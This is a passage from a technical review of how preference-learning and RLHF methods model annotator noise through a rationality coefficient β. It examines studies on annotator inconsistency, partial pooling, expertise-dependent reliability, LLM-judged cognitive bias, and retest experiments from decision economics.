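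The benefit could easily be small, because groups defined by age or education differ much less in β than the trainers in the earlier example. With one trainer at β = 1 and nine at 0.1, a method that treated them alike needed three times as many answers as one that weighted them by β to estimate small reward differences equally well. If half the annotators had a β of 1 and half had 1.5, it would need only about 4% more.

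### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reach a different conclusion about personal characteristics. They argue that many annotations do not express a stable preference, and they looked for people who contradict themselves in PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were from 0 to 100.

Researchers found 683 cases in PRISM in which one person rated nearly identical content twice. In 136 of these, or 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 contradictions in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They classified 25 as cases where the annotator probably had no preference, and 14 as cases where the annotator formed a judgement on the spot from whatever seemed important at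 that moment. They based these classifications on their own reading of the content, since nobody asked the annotators.

Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure, an inconsistency ratio, to test whether annotators' characteristics predict inconsistency. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and theme with at least five ratings, they divided the variance of the person's ratings by the variance expected in a random set of the same number of that person's ratings. For example, if someone rates five self-harm prompts 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90, the variance is 50. If random sets of five from all their ratings have an average variance of 500, the ratio is 0.1. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across themes.

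Ghafouri and colleagues fitted a regression to 2,216 ratios from 97 people, using 14 characteristics that included age, education, income, politics and psychological traits. None had a statistically significant effect at the 5% level. The researchers conclude that developers cannot screen out inconsistent annotators by demographic group. They say that PRISM gave the same result, but they print the regression only for PluriHarms.

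The ratio is an imperfect measure of noise. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harmfulness, so a careful annotator who rates a mild prompt 20 and a gruesome one 95 gets a high ratio, while someone who gives every prompt about self-harm an 85 without reading it gets a low one. Differences between annotators account for only about 11% of the variance that the characteristics leave unexplained, while themes account for about half. There was therefore not much of a stable personal trait to predict, at least as this ratio measures it.

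Ghafouri and colleagues also found that annotators with low ratios rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than those with high ratios. They present this as evidence that inconsistency is biased in one direction, which a standard noise model cannot easily represent. A tendency to give high harm ratings matters if a developer averages the ratings, but it matters less for comparisons, because a person who adds 13 points to every rating still puts the prompts in the same order.

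Their abstract overstates the effect of filtering. It gives the 13 points as the effect of removing inconsistent annotators, but the appendix reports that number as the gap between the consistent and inconsistent halves. Removing one half would move the average by about half as much. The abstract also says that filtering changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. According to the appendix, using only the consistent half changes 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and using only the inconsistent half changes 11 of them. The 18.6% is apparently the sum of the two.

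### Whether the two results conflict

Liu and colleagues found that annotators' characteristics are related to β, while Ghafouri and colleagues found that they hardly predict inconsistency. Both findings can be true, partly because β and inconsistency are different measures. A model with a shared reward gives a low β to someone with unusual tastes, like Carla in the earlier example, even if they never contradict themselves.

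Group averages can also differ but predict individuals poorly. If annotators over 55 had an average β of 1.28 and the rest an average of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, a large dataset would easily detect the difference. Yet a randomly chosen older annotator would have a lower β than a randomly chosen younger one about 35% of the time. Liu and colleagues do not report how much of the variation between people is explained by annotators' characteristics, which a developer would need to know before using age to judge anyone's answers.

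The evidence against a relationship is limited too. With only 97 people, the regression could have missed moderate effects. For example, the estimated difference between women and others was 0.044 (standard error 0.024), which is about half the standard deviation between annotators but barely distinguishable from zero.

### Partial pooling

A developer does not have to choose between a noisy estimate for each person and one value for a whole group. Partial pooling combines them. The estimate for each person is

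weight · (the person's own estimate) + (1 − weight) · (the group average)

with

weight = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance of the true values between people and V is the variance of the error in this person's estimate. When someone has answered few questions, V is large and the estimate stays near the group average.

Suppose the group's average β is 1 and true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, so τ² is 0.25. Several annotators each have an estimated β of 2 but have answered different numbers of questions. The table assumes that every question had the ideal difficulty.

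| Answers | Standard error of own estimate | Weight on own estimate | Partially pooled β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.35 | 0.12 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 1.73 |
| 500 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 1.93 |

The method gives little weight to an estimate of 2 after five answers because it is mostly luck, but the same estimate after 500 answers almost certainly reflects a real difference.

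The developer can estimate τ² from the same data. If the estimates for individual annotators have a variance of 0.7 and estimation error accounts for 0.45 of it on average, the remaining 0.25 is the estimated variance between people. If estimation error accounts for all the variance, the estimate of τ² is zero and every annotator gets the group average.

The developer can use characteristics in this method by pulling each person's estimate towards the value predicted for people like them. If people like the annotator with 20 answers had an average β of 1.28, and τ² were still 0.25, that annotator's pooled estimate would be 1.54 instead of 1.35. The prediction would matter less as more answers came in, so a wrong assumption about a demographic group does the most harm to people who have answered the fewest questions.

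### Partial pooling on PRISM

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies partial pooling to the scores that annotators gave in PRISM. He trains one reward model on everyone's preferences and then fits a straight line for each person:

score = slope · (predicted reward) + offset + noise

Someone who gives generous scores has a high offset, and someone who uses the whole scale from 0 to 100 has a steep slope. Raj estimates both for each person and pulls them towards the average with the formula above. (His paper uses β for the offset, which has nothing to do with the rationality coefficient.)

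Raj tested the method on 1,394 people by predicting scores left out of the fit. The typical error was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each person, and 23.3 with partial pooling, an improvement of 8.6% over the single line. The improvement fell to 5.9% when he left out entire conversations. Separate lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the single line, whereas partial pooling beat it from five ratings onwards. Partial pooling made predictions worse for 28% of people. Raj warns that pulling people towards the average may work against minority groups if their members tend to give fewer ratings.

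Most of the improvement comes from the offsets, which do not affect β. Pooled offsets with a common slope gave an improvement of 7.5%. When a person compares two answers, their offset applies to both and cancels, so only the slope can affect which answer wins. Raj's correction also leaves the accuracy of predicted choices unchanged at 68.3%, because a line with a positive slope keeps the answers in the same order. He applies the correction after training the reward model, so the experiment does not show whether individual slopes would improve the learned reward.

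The slope is related to β but is not the same thing, because the chance that a person scores the better answer higher depends on the slope divided by the size of the noise. Suppose one person has a slope of 10 points and normal noise with a standard deviation of 10, and another has a slope of 20 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 20. If two answers differ by 1 in reward, both people score the better one higher 76% of the time. They have the same β, although the second person's scores are twice as spread out.

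Raj also checked whether six characteristics (age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency) could replace the individual corrections. Most of them also appear in the model by Liu and colleagues. After a correction for multiple tests, only the relationship between gender and the offset remained, and it explained less than 2% of the variance. Age had no detectable relationship with the slope.

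This is the closest check on the results of Liu and colleagues because it uses the same dataset, but it does not refute them. Raj assumes the same amount of noise for every annotator, so his test would miss it if older people had ordinary slopes but less noise. Together with the regression on PluriHarms, it still suggests that annotators' characteristics are at best a weak starting point for estimating individual reliability.

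### Whether a difference in β is really a difference in taste

Economists debated models like this long before anyone applied them to language models. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's accuracy and its friendliness. We can infer only β times each weight from a person's choices. These products are 2 for accuracy and 1 for friendliness for Dana, 1 and 0.5 for Eli, and 1 and 2 for Farah.

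Eli's products are half of Dana's. He may have the same tastes as Dana but choose more noisily, or he may care half as much about both qualities and choose with the same β. Farah cares more about friendliness than accuracy, and no value of β can turn Dana's tastes into hers.

Liu and colleagues cite *The generalized multinomial logit model* (2010) as the source of their model. In that paper, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues argued that many differences between consumers are like the one between Dana and Eli, and they built a model in which both β and the weights can vary between people. On ten datasets, models with a varying β scored better on criteria that penalise extra parameters than a standard model in which only the weights vary.

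Hess and Train (2017) replied in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models* that the standard model can already describe people like Dana and Eli if it allows the weights to be correlated. Some people can then have high weights on everything and others low weights. This pattern may arise because people differ in β, or because those who care about accuracy also tend to care about friendliness. Hess and Train argue that none of these models can separate the two explanations. If a researcher assumes that β is the only source of the correlation, the estimated differences in β will also include the effects of any other sources.

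The objection applies more strongly to the model of Liu and colleagues, which has a single reward function and so cannot represent differences in taste. Raj reports that most of the variation in slopes on PRISM comes from differences in what raters value, not from noise in their ratings. The higher β of older annotators may therefore mean that they answer more carefully, or that the shared reward resembles their preferences.

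The two explanations call for different treatment. When reward differences are small, an annotator with a β of 1.28 influences the estimated reward about 28% more than one with a β of 1. If older annotators are less noisy, the extra influence makes good use of the data. If their tastes are merely closer to the shared reward, it moves the reward further towards those tastes, which raises their estimated β again and reduces everyone else's influence.

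A developer can check part of this by fitting a separate reward function for each age group. If one group's weights are a constant multiple of the other's, as with Dana and Eli, a difference in β describes the data well, although that difference may still reflect how strongly people care. If the ratios between the weights differ, as with Farah, the groups want different things. With 2,048 features per answer, each group's estimates would probably be too noisy for a clear result, so it would be more practical to test a few interpretable features, such as length or politeness.

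## Setting a separate coefficient for each comparison

A single β per annotator cannot capture that a specialist judges more reliably within their field, or that a trick question fools most people. Several methods therefore give each comparison its own β.

Using the same β for every comparison can produce a wrong ranking even if most people choose the better answer in every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. Annotators pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. A model with β = 1 for every pair assigns rewards of about 1.0 to A, 1.1 to B and 0 to C, so it ranks B first. Coefficients of 0.4, 0.2 and 2 for the three pairs would recover the true rewards.

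A developer can check for this problem without knowing the rewards, because log-odds add up across linked pairs only if one β applies to them all. In the example, the log-odds for A over B and B over C add up to 2.4, but those for A over C are only 0.4. The paper reports a test of this kind on 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare language models. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds did not fit this additive pattern, compared with 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). The misfit is small and could also come from pooling votes by people with different tastes.

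Choices alone cannot separate a β for each pair from the reward, so estimating these βs requires other information. Response time is one possible source. In a study analysed in the same paper, 25 people made 31,854 choices between tilted bars, and their average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. A response time provided 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, while a single choice provided almost none. But a slow answer may mean either that the options are close or that the difference is hard to see.

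### Expertise that depends on the question

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, make β a function of the two options being compared. Each of their four simulated annotators has an area of expertise. An annotator's β is at most 1 and falls along a bell curve as the options get further from that area. (The printed formula is missing a minus sign, so as written β would rise with distance.) The areas are wide enough that at least one annotator can judge any single behaviour well, but no annotator may be reliable on a pair that mixes two areas, such as a medical answer and a poem.

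They tested this on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. The learning algorithm, PEBBLE, trains an agent from comparisons of short clips. In one condition the algorithm picked an annotator at random, and in the others it picked the one with the highest β for the pair. It chose pairs in three ways: pairs on which several reward models disagreed, pairs of similar clips (which are more likely to fall within one area), or a mixture of the two. The table gives the average score out of 1,000 over five runs, with standard deviations.

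| Annotator | Pairs | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Highest β | Similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Highest β | Mixture | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing the expert clearly helped in the walking task. The improvement of 360 in pole balancing could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.13), given five runs and such large standard deviations, although Daniels-Koch and Freedman call it significant. The differences between the ways of choosing pairs are smaller still.

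The algorithm received each annotator's true β when it chose whom to ask, so the results show what it could achieve with perfect knowledge of their expertise. The paper acknowledges that such knowledge is impossible with real people and leaves estimating expertise to future work. The experiments also do not test whether knowing β helps interpret an answer.

In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) propose adjusting the Bradley-Terry model according to how well an annotator's answer is likely to match their true preferences. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, their reward models rewarded factual accuracy more than those trained with existing methods.

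### A β from a language model's verdict

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham, Trigoni and Booth, 2026) applies the idea to cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. In a famous example, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice, and judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

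A language model acting as judge reads the question, the answers and the recorded preference, and estimates the probability D that the preference reflects a bias. The coefficient is then

β = logistic(k · (θ − D))

where the logistic function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is 0.5, and k determines how sharply β changes around it. For the larger of their two datasets, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A D of 0.3 then gives a β of 0.95, a D of 0.5 gives 0.05, and a D of 0.6 gives 0.0025. The scale anchor is the convention that a fully trusted comparison has a β of 1.

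Horter and colleagues describe trying combinations of k and θ on validation data and keeping the one that best separated correct preferences from biased ones. For the smaller dataset, they report in their appendix that they instead set k to 100 and θ to the median D of all the answers, which requires no labels. The median suits data in which half of the answers are biased by design, but in ordinary data it would mark half of the answers as suspect however many were biased.

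The judge scores the chosen answer because a misleading question does not make every answer to it unreliable. A person trained in statistics may answer the Linda problem correctly, and discarding that answer would lose useful evidence. An ablation on the smaller dataset supports scoring the answer. The fine-tuned model answered correctly 54.6% of the time when D depended on the answer, compared with 9.4% when β depended on the question alone and 9.9% when β was fixed at 1.

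However, if β depends on which answer the person chose, the formula no longer gives valid choice probabilities. Suppose the correct answer has a reward 2 higher than the biased one, and β is 1 for a correct choice and 0.0025 for a biased one. The formula gives the correct choice a probability of 88% and the biased one 50%, which add up to 138%. β therefore acts as a weight on the recorded answer and does not measure how the person chooses.

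### The data and the results

Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions designed to elicit biases. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases. CogBias has 30,000 cases covering 30 biases, but they excluded the 1,000 cases about stereotyping. They reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one, then simulated human annotators by recording the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one.

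A single β for all the answers to a question cannot help with such data. If the reward of each answer can take any value, the answer with the larger total β gets the higher reward. Three biased labels outweigh one correct label whether β is 0.1 or 1, so each biased label must have less than a third of the correct label's β for the correct answer to get the higher reward. A steep formula makes this more likely. If D is 0.4 for the correct answer and 0.6 for the biased one, and θ is 0.4, a k of 30 gives totals of 0.5 for the correct answer and 0.0075 for the biased one. With a k of 5, the biased answer's total rises to 0.81, so it gets the higher reward.

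The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to maximize the reward model's scores. The table shows how often the resulting language model chose the correct answer on the CogBias test questions. Without this training, the same language model chose correctly 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels per correct label | β = 1 | β from the judge |
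|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels per correct one, the method improved on the untrained model by 25.2 percentage points. Other fixed values of β, and a random β for each question, did about as badly as β = 1. These results show that the method is better than ignoring the bias, but the total-β rule predicts that all the alternatives would fail. A more informative baseline would have deleted every comparison with D above θ, which is nearly what setting k = 30 does.

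Horter and colleagues assess their reward model mainly through the language model trained on it. They also report that this reward model scored their language model's output higher than the output of the β = 1 version on 71.8% of the test questions. This is weak evidence because their language model was trained to get high scores from that same reward model.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. On BRU, the model chose correctly 49.2% of the time. The baselines scored 10%, but guessing between two answers would do as well as the model. Its 8.3-point gain over the untrained model was not significant, with only 21 test questions. The BRU-trained model also scored 44.3%, against 37.7% for the untrained model, on CogBias questions about anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information. With a different language model, Qwen3-8B, the method raised accuracy on CogBias from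 45.8% to 60.0%.

Accuracy on TruthfulQA, an unrelated test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell by 0.5 points, which was not significant. This rules out a large loss on that test but is weak evidence about other skills, such as writing or programming.

### Does a low β reduce a comparison's influence?

Horter and colleagues describe a low β as downweighting a comparison. This is true early in training but can become false later. If d is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one, the training loss is −log σ(β · d), where σ is the logistic function. The strength with which the comparison pushes d upwards is

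β · (1 − σ(β · d))

The first factor falls as β falls, but the second rises when d is positive. The table compares this pull with the pull under two other ways of discounting a label. One multiplies the loss by 0.1. The other, proposed in *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), assumes that each label has its own probability of having been reversed, here 45%. All three methods reduce the pull to a tenth of its usual size when d is 0.

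| Reward difference d | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | Loss multiplied by 0.1 | 45% chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.073 | 0.10 | 0.00001 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.0047 | 0.0083 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.027 | 0.000005 | 0.000008 |

Comparisons with β = 1 and β = 0.1 produce equal gradients when the reward difference d is about 3.1. At d = 10, the gradient from the comparison with β = 0.1 is about 600 times larger. An annotator with a low β is expected to choose the worse option often, so if such a person chooses consistently, the fitted reward difference is very large. If 90% of labels favour one answer, the fitted difference is 2.2 at β = 1 and 22 at β = 0.1.

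That inference is right if the annotator is noisy, as in the simulations by Daniels-Koch and Freedman, but wrong if the annotator is biased, because a bias pushes people towards the same mistake. If most annotators fall for the Linda problem and the data contain few correct answers to it, lowering β for the biased labels could eventually increase the wrong answer's advantage.

This probably did little harm in the experiments on CogBias. The pull of a comparison cannot exceed its β, so three biased labels with a β of 0.0025 each can outweigh a trusted correct label only after the correct answer's reward leads by more than 5. The risk is greater with a formula that gives suspect labels a β of 0.1 or 0.3, and with questions that have only biased labels.

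Multiplying a comparison's loss by a weight keeps its pull in the same proportion to an ordinary comparison's at every d. *RE-PO* (2025) uses the estimated probability that each label is correct as the weight. But research summarised in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) found that weights on the loss stop mattering if a neural network trains until it fits every example. Factors inside the logistic function keep their effect, and *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) finds that they matter most late in training and have the opposite effect at the start, which agrees with the table. A developer who weights the loss should therefore stop training before the network memorises the suspect labels.

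Xu and colleagues treat suspect labels as a lapse rate does, but they estimate a separate chance of reversal for each comparison. A label has no effect on training when that chance is 50%, and above 50% it counts as evidence for the rejected answer. They estimate the chance from the answers' length, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the gap in estimated reward. As with a lapse rate, the method may discount correct labels that contradict the model's mistakes.

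### Checking the judge

The judge's accuracy largely determines how well the method works. On BRU, the judge was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which gave the biased answer the higher D in 98% of pairs. On CogBias, the judge was a much smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. The researchers showed it each pair of answers in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first position, and asked which answer was more biased. Its accuracy on validation pairs reached 82.2% only after a correction.

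The correction was necessary because the smaller judge consistently picked the wrong answer for some biases. The researchers checked 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed the judge's scores where it was wrong more often than right. This turns a judge that is right 10% of the time into one that is right 90% of the time. But with only 20 examples, a weaker judge that is right 60% of the time on some bias has about a 13% chance of getting more than half of them wrong, and the correction would then make it worse.

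Accuracy varied widely between biases even after the correction. For the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with β = 1. For the four on which the judge was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most 1 percentage point.

Horter and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the method is fairly insensitive to the judge's mistakes. They added noise to D until the judge's accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. The average gap in β was 1.84 times as large on pairs the judge got right as on pairs it got wrong before the noise was added, and 1.12 times as large afterward. They did not retrain any model on the noisy scores. With three biased labels per correct one, a helpful gap in β must be large enough to outweigh all three, so the differences between biases are better evidence of how the method depends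 on the judge.

People who check the judge may miss its errors, because people and language models can share a bias. *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 preference datasets and found that human labels favour longer answers, and that reward models learn this tendency. LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations* warns that labels from a language model remain biased even after people verify them, and uses feedback from real users instead. User feedback would not help here, because the judge is supposed to correct human feedback. The check needs questions whose correct answers are known independently.

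Horter and colleagues used the answers to labelled questions to correct the judge's scores and tune the formula. They stress that the judge itself was not trained on correct answers, but the method still used 580 labelled questions, 20 for each of 29 biases. The correction also requires knowing which bias each question tests. Ordinary preference data don't include this information, and a bias that nobody has labelled would go uncorrected.

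A developer with labelled questions could use them more directly. They could group real annotators' answers by the judge's score for the question and measure how often people in each group choose correctly. If people in some group choose correctly only 27% of the time, the log-odds are −1, so even a β of zero would be too high. The formula used by Horter and colleagues cannot represent accuracy below chance, but a probability of reversal can. Another option is to tune each comparison's weight to improve the reward model's performance on validation data, as *DORM* (2025) does. Its 12-billion-parameter reward model, trained on 50,000 examples, reached 90.5% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

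Many preferences have no correct answer, and for those a low D is only the judge's opinion that the person is being reasonable. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they want, and they limit the method to situations where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. The Linda problem meets that condition because probability theory gives it a correct answer, but a preference for a blunt answer over a tactful one does not.

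## Measuring choice noise by asking the same question again

A developer without labelled questions can still measure how noisy a person's choices are by asking that person to compare the same two options again. If the answers differ, they cannot both match one fixed preference. The developer does not need to know what either option is worth, or even which is better.

### From agreement to log-odds

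Retest agreement is how often one person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Suppose a person picks the better of two options with probability p each time, and the second answer does not depend on the first. The person picks the better option twice with probability p² and the worse option twice with probability (1 − p)², so

retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving this for p gives

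p = ½ · [1 + √(2 · agreement − 1)]

| Retest agreement | p | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 75% | 0.85 | 1.76 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 2.06 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 2.89 |

Someone who gives the same answer 80% of the time when asked a question twice makes a mistake in only about 11% of answers. Mismatches are more common than mistakes because a mistake in either answer alone causes a mismatch.

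The log-odds of 2.06 are β times the reward difference between those two options, so they are not an estimate of β.

The estimate is also imprecise. If 100 repeated questions give 80% agreement, the 95% interval for the log-odds of p runs from about 1.6 to 2.7. The formula also tends to exaggerate the consistency of people who answer almost at random. A person who flips a coin could easily reach 55% agreement by luck, which gives a p of 0.66 instead of 0.5. If agreement is below 50%, the formula has no solution for p.

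### When some pairs are harder than others

Developers who repeat each question only once have to average over many pairs, which can make the formula badly wrong. Suppose a person is certain about half the pairs and flips a coin on the rest. Their answers agree 100% of the time on the first half and 50% on the second, or 75% overall. The formula then gives a p of about 0.85, but the true p is 1 for the first half and 0.5 for the second.

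It also overstates the average p, which is 0.75. Agreement depends on the square of the distance between p and one half, so pairs with p far from one half count for more. The formula can overstate or understate the average log-odds. For equal numbers of pairs with log-odds of 0 and 1, it gives 0.68 when the average is 0.5. For equal numbers with log-odds of 0.5 and 4, it gives 1.75 when the average is 2.25.

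It takes at least four answers to each question to detect whether pairs differ in difficulty. If a person picks the first option with probability p, two answers match with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), and three match with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p). Averaged over pairs, both depend only on the mean of p(1 − p), so a mixture of easy and hard pairs can produce the same match rates as pairs that are all of medium difficulty. Four answers can reveal the difference because the chance of an even split depends on the square of p(1 − p).

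Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, provide data for this check. They asked 103 students in Zurich to choose between the lotteries in each of 37 pairs, and repeated each pair four times in random order. According to their published counts, any two of a student's answers to the same pair matched about 89.7% of the time. The formula gives a p of 0.946 and log-odds of 2.9. The table compares the splits that this p predicts with those they observed.

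| Split of four answers | Predicted if p is 0.946 for every pair | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 80.0% | 81.2% |
| 3–1 | 18.5% | 13.4% |
| 2–2 | 1.6% | 5.4% |

Even splits were more than three times as common as predicted, so a single p does not describe these choices. Students changed their answer at least once on 50.5% of the pairs designed to be hard but on only 1.5% of the easy ones, which implies log-odds of about 1.6 and 5.6. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people make the same choice in 75% to 85% of repeated risky decisions. That converts to log-odds of 1.8 to 2.4, but here too the log-odds for a typical hard or easy decision may be far outside that range.

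### Tracing a choice curve

Researchers can avoid averaging over pairs by repeating each question often enough to measure its choice rate, as Mosteller and Nogee (1951) did in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*. Their approach came from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who had asked people to repeatedly compare the same stimuli, such as two lights, and ranked the lights by how often people judged each one brighter.

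Moscati describes the experiment in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard repeatedly decided whether to accept a bet. If they accepted, they rolled five dice and won a prize if they beat a poker hand the experimenters showed them. Otherwise they lost 5 cents. They knew the odds, played with real money, and could win between 2.5 cents and $5.07.

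As the prize for a given hand rises, a person accepts the bet more often. Mosteller and Nogee looked for the prize that the person accepted half the time and treated the person as indifferent at that prize. They set the utility of $0 to 0 and the utility of losing 5 cents to −1. If the chance of winning is w, indifference means that w times the utility of the prize equals 1 − w. That prize therefore has a utility of 2 for a hand that the person beats one time in three, and 5 for a hand that the person beats one time in six. Seven hands gave seven points on each person's utility curve.

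As with the holiday tickets, β affects only how steeply the acceptance rate rises around the crossing point. Suppose a player accepts the one-in-six bet half the time when the prize is 30 cents, so that 30 cents has a utility of 5. With the same prize, the one-in-three bet is worth 5/3 − 2/3 = 1. If the player accepts that bet 95% of the time, the log-odds are 2.94, and β is also 2.94 because the utility lost with 5 cents is set to 1.

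Mosteller and Nogee could not find a utility curve for one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. If β is close to zero, the acceptance rate is near 50% at every prize, so there is no prize at which the curve clearly crosses 50%. For the other participants, they used the fitted curves to predict decisions about more complicated bets with two hands and two prizes. They judged the predictions disappointing but right in general direction. The errors need not come from the utility estimates, since people may also misjudge complicated odds or enjoy gambling for its own sake.

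Later experiments confirmed that people often answer the same question differently when asked again. In 1969, Amos Tversky offered people ten pairs of gambles 20 times each, with other questions in between, and many did not always choose the same gamble from a pair. John Hey and Chris Orme (1994) and Hey (2001) found the same inconsistency in repeated choices between gambles.

### People who switch on purpose

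The retest formula assumes that people switch because each answer contains a fresh random error. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) tested a different explanation in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*. They gave 80 undergraduates ten choices between two lotteries. In the first part, each choice appeared three times in identical form, spaced well apart and without warning. In a later part, seven of the choices appeared three times in a row, and participants knew this in advance. Each person was paid for one randomly selected round, so nobody could benefit from spreading bets across the repeats.

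In three of the ten choices, one lottery was at least as good as the other whatever happened. Three others were easy, and four were hard. One hard choice was between a lottery that paid 38 tokens with 75% probability and 77 otherwise, and a lottery that paid 16 or 94 tokens with equal probability. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar.

Ninety percent of people changed at least one answer when the repeats were far apart, and 71% did so when the repeats came in a row. Because these figures count anyone who changed even one answer, they are a poor measure of how often a typical answer changes. The next table gives the share of people who changed their answer on each question.

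| Type of question | Repeats far apart | Repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|
| One lottery at least as good in every case | 0–6% | 0% |
| Easy | 0–3% | 1–6% |
| Hard | 39–51% | 33–48% |

On hard questions, the average was about 46% with spaced repeats and 41% with consecutive ones. These correspond to retest agreement of about 70% and 73%, so people were hardly more consistent when they knew they were answering the same question again.

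However, switching was spread across people differently with spaced and consecutive repeats. If everyone were equally likely to switch on a given hard question, and switches were independent across questions, about 91% of people would have switched at least once with spaced repeats, and 90% did. The same calculation gives 88% for consecutive repeats, but only 70% switched. With consecutive repeats, some people therefore switched repeatedly while others never did, which looks more like a strategy than random error.

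Most people who switched answers described switching as a strategy too. Of the 52 people who changed an answer during the consecutive repeats and whose explanations two coders classified the same way, 41 said they had done so deliberately. Many mentioned hedging or diversification. Six said they had changed their mind, and none called the switch a mistake. The median person took 7 seconds over the first of three consecutive hard questions but only 2 seconds over each repeat, about the time needed to move the mouse, so people were probably not weighing the lotteries again.

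Agranov and Ortoleva also let people pay one token, or 5 cents, for the computer to choose by a coin flip, and 29% did so at least once. In a smaller experiment with stakes ten times as high, 13 of 26 students still varied their answers to a single repeated question. Answers also varied for 34% of people choosing between payments at different dates and 42% of people dividing money between themselves and others.

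They conclude that deliberate mixing is the main reason people give inconsistent answers, but acknowledge that this result depends on how random error is modeled. A model in which a new error arises at every answer, even to a question the person has just seen, could also explain switching between consecutive repeats.

### Error or deliberate mixing

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that ordinary error explains why people switch answers when a question is repeated at intervals. Agranov and Ortoleva had found that the difference in expected utility between the options added little to predictions of switching once they accounted for whether a question was hard. But the options differed in expected value by at most 7.25 tokens in the four hard questions and by at least 15 in the easy ones, so the "hard" label already captured most of what the utility difference could explain.

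The 37 pairs in the Zurich experiment included the seven that Agranov and Ortoleva had repeated in a row, plus 30 new ones of intermediate difficulty. As the Boltzmann choice model predicts, students chose more consistently when the two lotteries were further apart in expected utility (a correlation of 0.71 across pairs).

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then asked the same students to choose a mixture directly. For each pair of lotteries, a student picked one of five urns. Each urn held four balls, with zero to four of them standing for one lottery and the rest for the other. If the students had deliberately varied their four earlier answers, the proportions in those answers should resemble the mixture they now chose. Among the 945 cases in which students chose an urn with both kinds of ball, the proportions matched their earlier answers exactly in only 15%.

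Based on this result, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reject the idea that inconsistent answers reflect deliberate mixing. Even a student who tossed a suitably weighted coin before each answer would match exactly only about 40% of the time, but the observed rate is far lower. In 61% of the cases where a student chose a mixture, they had given the same answer all four times. About half the inconsistent sets of answers concerned pairs for which the student later chose no mixture.

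These findings concern repeats that are far apart and unannounced. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that people sometimes want to randomize when the opportunity is obvious, but note that announcing the repeats may suggest that people are expected to vary their answers. In their last experiment, 56 of 221 people (25%) paid for a coin flip at least once, close to the 29% that Agranov and Ortoleva found.

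This disagreement is a reason to use spaced, unannounced repeats when estimating β. If someone deliberately alternates between two answers, the switching rate reflects their strategy rather than choice noise. Deliberate switching could even push agreement below 50%, where the retest formula has no solution.

### Separating error from other reasons for switching

Memory makes people look more consistent than they are. Suppose a person picks the better option 75% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.1 and retest agreement of 62.5%. If the person remembers and repeats 40% of the first answers, agreement rises to 77.5% and the formula gives log-odds of 1.9. A developer can test for this by varying the gap between repeats. If agreement falls as the gap grows and then levels off, the level it reaches is probably unaffected by memory. The drop could also come from people changing their minds,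 which becomes more likely over longer gaps.

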